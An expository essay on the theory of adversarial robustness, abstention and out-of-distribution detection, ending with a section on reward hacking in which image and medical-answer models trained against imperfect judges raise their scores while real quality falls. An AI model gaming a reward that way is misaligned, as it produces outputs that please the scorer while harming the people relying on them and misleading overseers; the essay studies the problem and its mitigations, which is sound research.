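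The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\varepsilon' = (1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon/2$. With $\alpha = 0$, this is Tramèr's result, and the classifier has to be robust at only half the distance. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the detector must label everything up to half the bound, and the classifier has to be robust at three quarters of it. With $\alpha = 1$, refusing brings no benefit. Chen and colleagues also proved that no general construction can do better, so refusing can reduce the required distance by at most a factor of two, and by less when the detector has to label more inputs.

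A practical version of the detector runs a ten-step gradient search around each input and refuses to classify it if the label changes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, under attacks designed for the complete system, it reached 57.1% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the same network with a confidence threshold. By Tramèr's theorem, the detector's result implies that a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. Classifiers had already reached well above that, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt the result.

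### Attackers with limited computing

A detector is robust in Tramèr's sense only if no wrongly accepted picture exists within the bound. In practice, it would be enough if nobody could find one. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) uses this difference with digital signatures, short codes that are infeasible to forge. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match its contents. A realistic attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered input. But because signatures are short, a valid one is only a small change away, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it.

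The theorem doesn't apply to this detector, since it isn't robust against unlimited search. But the signature shows only that nobody has tampered with the input, and the detector would reject unaltered photographs that lack a signature along with the altered ones.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit the computing power of both attacker and defender and let the attacker submit any inputs, not only altered photographs. They prove that every classification task that is learnable with enough computing power to spare has an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power, a defence that withstands every attacker with much less, or both. "Much less" means below roughly the square root of the stronger side's budget.

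Their defence uses two classifiers and flags some inputs because the two labels disagree. A disagreement proves that at least one label is wrong, because each input has only one correct label. The defence therefore detects these inputs by classifying them a second time, which fits the idea that detection and classification are closely related. The guarantee is weak in practice, though. With one choice of constants, it ensures only that an attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of the inputs or changes the share of flagged inputs by at least 0.1 percentage points.

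The argument fails for tasks with many correct answers, such as writing text, because two correct answers can differ. In the first version of *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. They also showed that detection isn't always easier by constructing a task with many correct answers in which a defender can answer correctly but, under cryptographic assumptions, can't detect the attack.

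### Learning when to abstain

Other results show that abstaining can be much easier than labelling everything when perturbations are unbounded. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let an attacker choose the test inputs freely, but gave the learner the whole unlabelled batch before it had to answer. For families of classifiers with low VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, their method makes few errors on the test inputs and would refuse few natural ones.

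In a later model, inputs arrive one at a time. Each is either drawn at random from a natural source or chosen by an adversary, and the learner never finds out which. The learner sees the correct label after each answer and is penalized for abstaining only on natural inputs.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes from A to B at an unknown threshold. A learner that must always answer can be wrong every time, because an adversary can keep choosing numbers between the highest known A and the lowest known B. If the learner abstains in this gap, it never makes a mistake. After $n$ natural inputs, the next one falls in the gap with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, so on average the learner abstains on no more than about 20 of the first 10,000.

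This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem. A detector can be robust at $\varepsilon$ only if, excluding the examples it gets wrong, real examples of different classes are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Two numbers on opposite sides of a threshold can have different correct labels however close they are, so we can't infer the label of a refused number from the nearest accepted one.

Most families of classifiers are harder to work with. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that a learner that doesn't know the natural source may have to trade errors against abstentions. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, an adversary may be able to force either $T^a$ errors or $T^{1-a}$ abstentions on natural inputs over $T$ inputs, up to a constant factor. With a million inputs and $a = 1/2$, that is a thousand errors or a thousand abstentions, ignoring the constant.

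*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) extended the model to labels that no classifier in the family fits perfectly. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, its algorithm limits both the abstentions on natural inputs and the errors beyond those of the best classifier in the family to about $T^{2/3}$ in a stream of $T$ inputs, so both approach zero as a share of the stream as it grows. But for linear classifiers, the limit on abstentions also includes a term that grows as $d^2 \log d$, where $d$ is the number of values in an input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, that term is about 76 million before constants and further logarithms, so the guarantee would be informative only for streams much longer than that.

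## What can be learned about inputs that belong to no class

Tramèr's theorem turns a detector into a classifier because his detector outputs a class whenever it accepts an input. A detector that outputs only "some class" or "none" is less useful for this purpose, because even a perfect one gives the same output for a 3 and a 7. A perfect classifier of digits, in turn, may still label static as a digit. Since being able to do one task doesn't imply being able to do the other, a proof that one is hard to learn is little evidence about the difficulty of the other. However, ten perfect detectors, one for each digit, would together classify every digit.

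A dataset of digits has examples on both sides of the boundary between 3s and 7s, but on only one side of the boundary between digits and everything else. Engineers can add static or photographs of cows, but no collection represents everything that isn't a digit. Leslie Valiant, who introduced the standard theory of learning from examples, remarked in 1984 that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but "may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) quote this remark to motivate their study of learning from examples on only one side of a boundary, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*.

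### Two boundaries that fit the same data

Suppose a program sorts fruit by diameter. Its training data are three cherries of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 cm and three oranges of 6.8, 7.4 and 8.0 cm. Two rules fit all six:

- Rule A: below 5 cm is a cherry, and anything else is an orange.
- Rule B: the same, except that anything below 1 cm or above 10 cm is "none".

Rule A labels a football 22 cm wide an orange, while rule B labels it "none". Another thousand cherries and oranges wouldn't decide between the rules unless one of them were under 1 cm or over 10 cm wide. They would help locate the cut-off between the two fruits, because every unusually large cherry or small orange narrows the range where the cut-off can lie.

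A cautious learner can accept only the inputs that every rule fitting the data would accept. Ben-David and colleagues call this set the closure. If we assume that oranges occupy a single interval of diameters, the closure runs from 6.8 to 8.0 cm and excludes the football. After 100 oranges, the next one falls outside the closure with probability less than 2%. Data from one class are therefore sufficient if the assumption about the boundary's shape is strong enough.

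This can fail under a slightly weaker assumption. Suppose each object has two measurements, and a straight line separates the class from everything else. A learner given examples from both sides can soon tell roughly where the line is. With examples from the class alone, the closure is the polygon whose corners are the outermost examples. If all the members of the class lie on a circle, then no matter how many the learner has seen, every new one falls outside the polygon. A theorem from 1989 that Ben-David and colleagues cite implies that no other method would succeed in every such case either.

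### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the problem in general. The learner gets labelled examples from a familiar source. Each test input comes from an unknown outside source with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise from the familiar one. A classifier $h$ with an extra "none" answer has an error $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ on outside ones, so its total error is

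$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest in its family of classifiers as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources under consideration. Fang and colleagues proved that this requires

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

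for every pair and every $\alpha$ below 1. In other words, a single classifier must be able to come as close as one likes to the lowest error on familiar inputs and, at the same time, to the lowest error on outside ones.

The condition fails when the sources overlap. Suppose the familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the outside inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8. Accepting everything gives no errors on the familiar inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on the outside inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But between 0.8 and 1, no rule can classify inputs from both sources correctly. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, accepting the inputs in that range adds 2% to the total error and rejecting them adds 18%. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, these figures are reversed. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the learner can't know which to choose.

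Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can be impossible even when the sources never produce the same input. Their theorem covers any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, as long as each input has at least one classifier in the family that rejects it and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible.

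They found several situations in which detection is learnable:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, the sources don't overlap, and the network is large enough.
- There are finitely many possible familiar sources. For each, the family has a classifier that is nearly the best on that source and on every outside source that might accompany it.
- The familiar and outside inputs together fill a known region fairly evenly, and some classifier in a family of limited complexity makes no errors. Gaps in the training data then indicate where the outside inputs are.
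- Every outside input is more than a fixed distance from every familiar one, within a bounded space of inputs.

Digital pictures meet the requirement of finitely many inputs, but this helps little in practice. A program that accepts only pictures it has already seen would satisfy the definition, but a guarantee for every possible source would require about as many training pictures as there are possible pictures, which is 10 to the power 7,398 for the CIFAR-10 format. The distance requirement is more realistic for separating digits from photographs of textures than for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Fang and colleagues call the theory of such similar datasets an open question.

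### Letting the amount of data vary

The definition above requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every possible source. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. In non-uniform learnability, which they compare it with, the learner must eventually stop with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the source. All the rows below assume that the familiar and outside sources share no inputs.

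| Further assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Outside inputs are more than a known distance $\tau$ away | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of one source changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | Impossible | Impossible |
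| The familiar region is convex and its inputs don't pile up on the edge | Possible | Impossible |

If the gap $\tau$ is known, a program can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an outside input, and as training examples are added, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all the familiar inputs. If that region has a maximum size, a fixed number of balls of radius $\tau$ covers it, which gives a uniform guarantee. But in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, covering just a ball of radius $2\tau$ takes at least $2^{3072}$ of these balls, or about $10^{925}$.

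For the first row, Garov and Chaudhuri use rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Familiar inputs are spread evenly over the interval, every outside input equals the missing number $x$, and half the test inputs come from each source. The training data don't reveal $x$. If the learner accepts a share $p$ of the interval, it rejects $1-p$ of the familiar inputs and accepts a randomly placed $x$ with probability $p$. Its expected error is

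$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 p = \tfrac12,$$

whatever it does. This family of rules has a VC dimension of 1, so the difficulty has nothing to do with complexity. The result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some rule in the family is perfect and the family is learnable in the ordinary way.

These are worst cases, and practical detectors do much better than guessing on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier, such as a gap between the sources. That explanation seems right for unfamiliar photographs.

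*GradPCA* (2025) proves, however, that for any detector and any source of familiar inputs, there is another source whose inputs the detector can tell apart from the familiar ones no better than by guessing. The paper therefore treats an input as familiar if it lies in the region where the model can classify correctly, and makes no assumption about where other inputs come from.

### Seeing the test inputs in advance

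Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the impossibility results because their learner receives the whole unlabelled batch of test inputs before it classifies or rejects any of them. The learner first fits a classifier $h$ to $n$ labelled examples. An adversary who knows $h$, the training data and the learner's program then replaces any number of $n$ natural test inputs with inputs of any kind. The learner then selects which inputs in the resulting batch to reject.

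The algorithm Rejectron searches for a second classifier in the family that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on a large share of the batch. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier is left.

Suppose the task is to label objects "orange" or "not orange", and each classifier in the family labels as oranges all objects whose diameter falls within some interval. After training on the six fruits, $h$ might label everything from 5 cm to 100 cm as an orange. The interval from 5 to 10 cm fits the training data equally well, but if 30 of 100 test objects are footballs, the two classifiers label those 30% differently. Rejectron therefore declines to label anything above 10 cm. With a tolerance of 5%, it might still label one football as an orange, which the guarantee allows.

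The correct rule is itself in the family and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on more than the tolerated share of the accepted inputs, the correct rule would be a classifier of the kind Rejectron is looking for, so the search couldn't have ended. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it seldom refuses new inputs from the same source. For a family with VC dimension $d$, errors on the batch and refusals among the original natural inputs are each at most

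$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

as a share of $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For intervals, $d$ is 2. With $\delta$ at 1%, the bound is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. A family with a VC dimension of a million, a modest figure for a neural network, would need about 7 billion training examples and as many test inputs to bring the bound down to 10%.

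The guarantee depends on several premises:

- The learner may abstain. If all the training examples are identical, they contain no information about anything else, and a learner that must answer can be wrong on every other input.
- The test inputs are available in advance. Otherwise, an adversary who finds one accepted mistake can fill the whole batch with copies of it. The copies are conspicuous only to a learner that sees the batch.
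- Some rule in the family is always correct, in training and in testing. If the best rule errs on a share $\eta$ of both, no method can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. An error rate of 1% can therefore cost something like 10%.
- The family has a limited VC dimension.

Rejectron may refuse any number of inputs in the altered batch, so if every test input is a football, it may refuse them all, as it should. The training examples may all have the same label, so the method can be applied to distinguishing "some object" from "none", provided the true boundary belongs to the chosen family. For photographs, nobody knows a family that is both small enough and certain to contain the boundary.

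Computation is another obstacle. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, explain that the task is probably intractable even for very simple rules without assumptions about the training source. Their algorithm is efficient for many kinds of rule, but the training inputs must come from a known type of source, such as strings of random bits. It repeatedly looks for a polynomial that takes large values far more often on the test inputs than on the training inputs, and refuses the test inputs responsible. Photographs don't follow any of the distributions covered by the algorithm's guarantee.

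### Accepting only clear cases

Some uses don't require the exact boundary. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest rule that separates the examples might also accept an extremely tiny screwdriver, which is cheap to make but useless. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned originals, which the system can't copy exactly, so nothing it made would qualify. They want a "conservative concept" between these extremes, so that the system makes a fairly average screwdriver.

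Suppose a system is meant to make screwdrivers. Training a classifier and making whatever it most confidently labels a screwdriver risks the same failures as fooling images, because the training examples of non-screwdrivers rarely include the odd objects that such a search finds. Requiring products that a second program can't tell from real screwdrivers may be impossible, because that program might notice a shade of paint that the system can't reproduce. Comparing only the important features relies on a program to extract them, and that program can have adversarial examples of its own.

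Another suggestion is to accept only the instances that are unambiguously positive. This resembles the closure, and the fruit example shows the difficulty. If any set of diameters could be correct, the only clear oranges are those of exactly 6.8, 7.4 and 8.0 cm. If the correct rule must be "everything above some cut-off", every object wider than 6.8 cm is a clear orange, including the football. The answer is sensible only if we assume the rule is an interval. How conservative the concept is depends on which rules one considers possible, which the examples don't determine. Taylor and colleagues doubted whether conservative concepts are "a natural kind", meaning a category that exists apart from our intuitions about caution.

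### Searching for a high score

A misplaced boundary is most harmful when a program searches for inputs that score well. As with detectors, a search can find errors too rare to show up in a random test, and it tends to select the ones that raise the score most.

Reinforcement learning runs such a search on a large scale. A model generates outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied image generators trained this way. One of the judges, HPS, had learned to predict which images people prefer. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults, such as a distorted tennis racket or duplicated limbs. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

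Training a generator with 7 billion parameters on HPS scores raised its aesthetics rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding another judge that looked for visible faults raised realism to 0.661 and lowered aesthetics to 0.582. These ratings came from GPT-4o, not people, and HPS training increased realism in a smaller generator that had started at only 0.355. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which scores from a version of HPS kept rising after image quality had collapsed and colours had become garish at around step 160.

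The same thing happens with text. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, with a weaker model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this divergence, although the stronger judge is also a model and could make new errors as the answers change. Scoring each answer on a random half of the criteria, redrawn at every step, raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. On science questions, the same method raised that average from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

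*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that a judge can prevent this by ranking good outputs correctly, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere, because the damage comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring outputs. A common form of training multiplies each output's probability by a constant times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model stays close to its original behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an output by 0.5 makes it about 148 times as likely as it should be relative to the others. Underrating a good output by the same amount makes it rare, which matters little if there are many other good ones.

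This favours a conservative judge that gives a low score to anything unclear, even if some unusual but good outputs also score low. The judge must still be right about the outputs the search reaches, and those outputs change during training. In the medical experiment, the two judges' scores rose together for about 240 steps, so a test that stopped there would not have revealed a problem.
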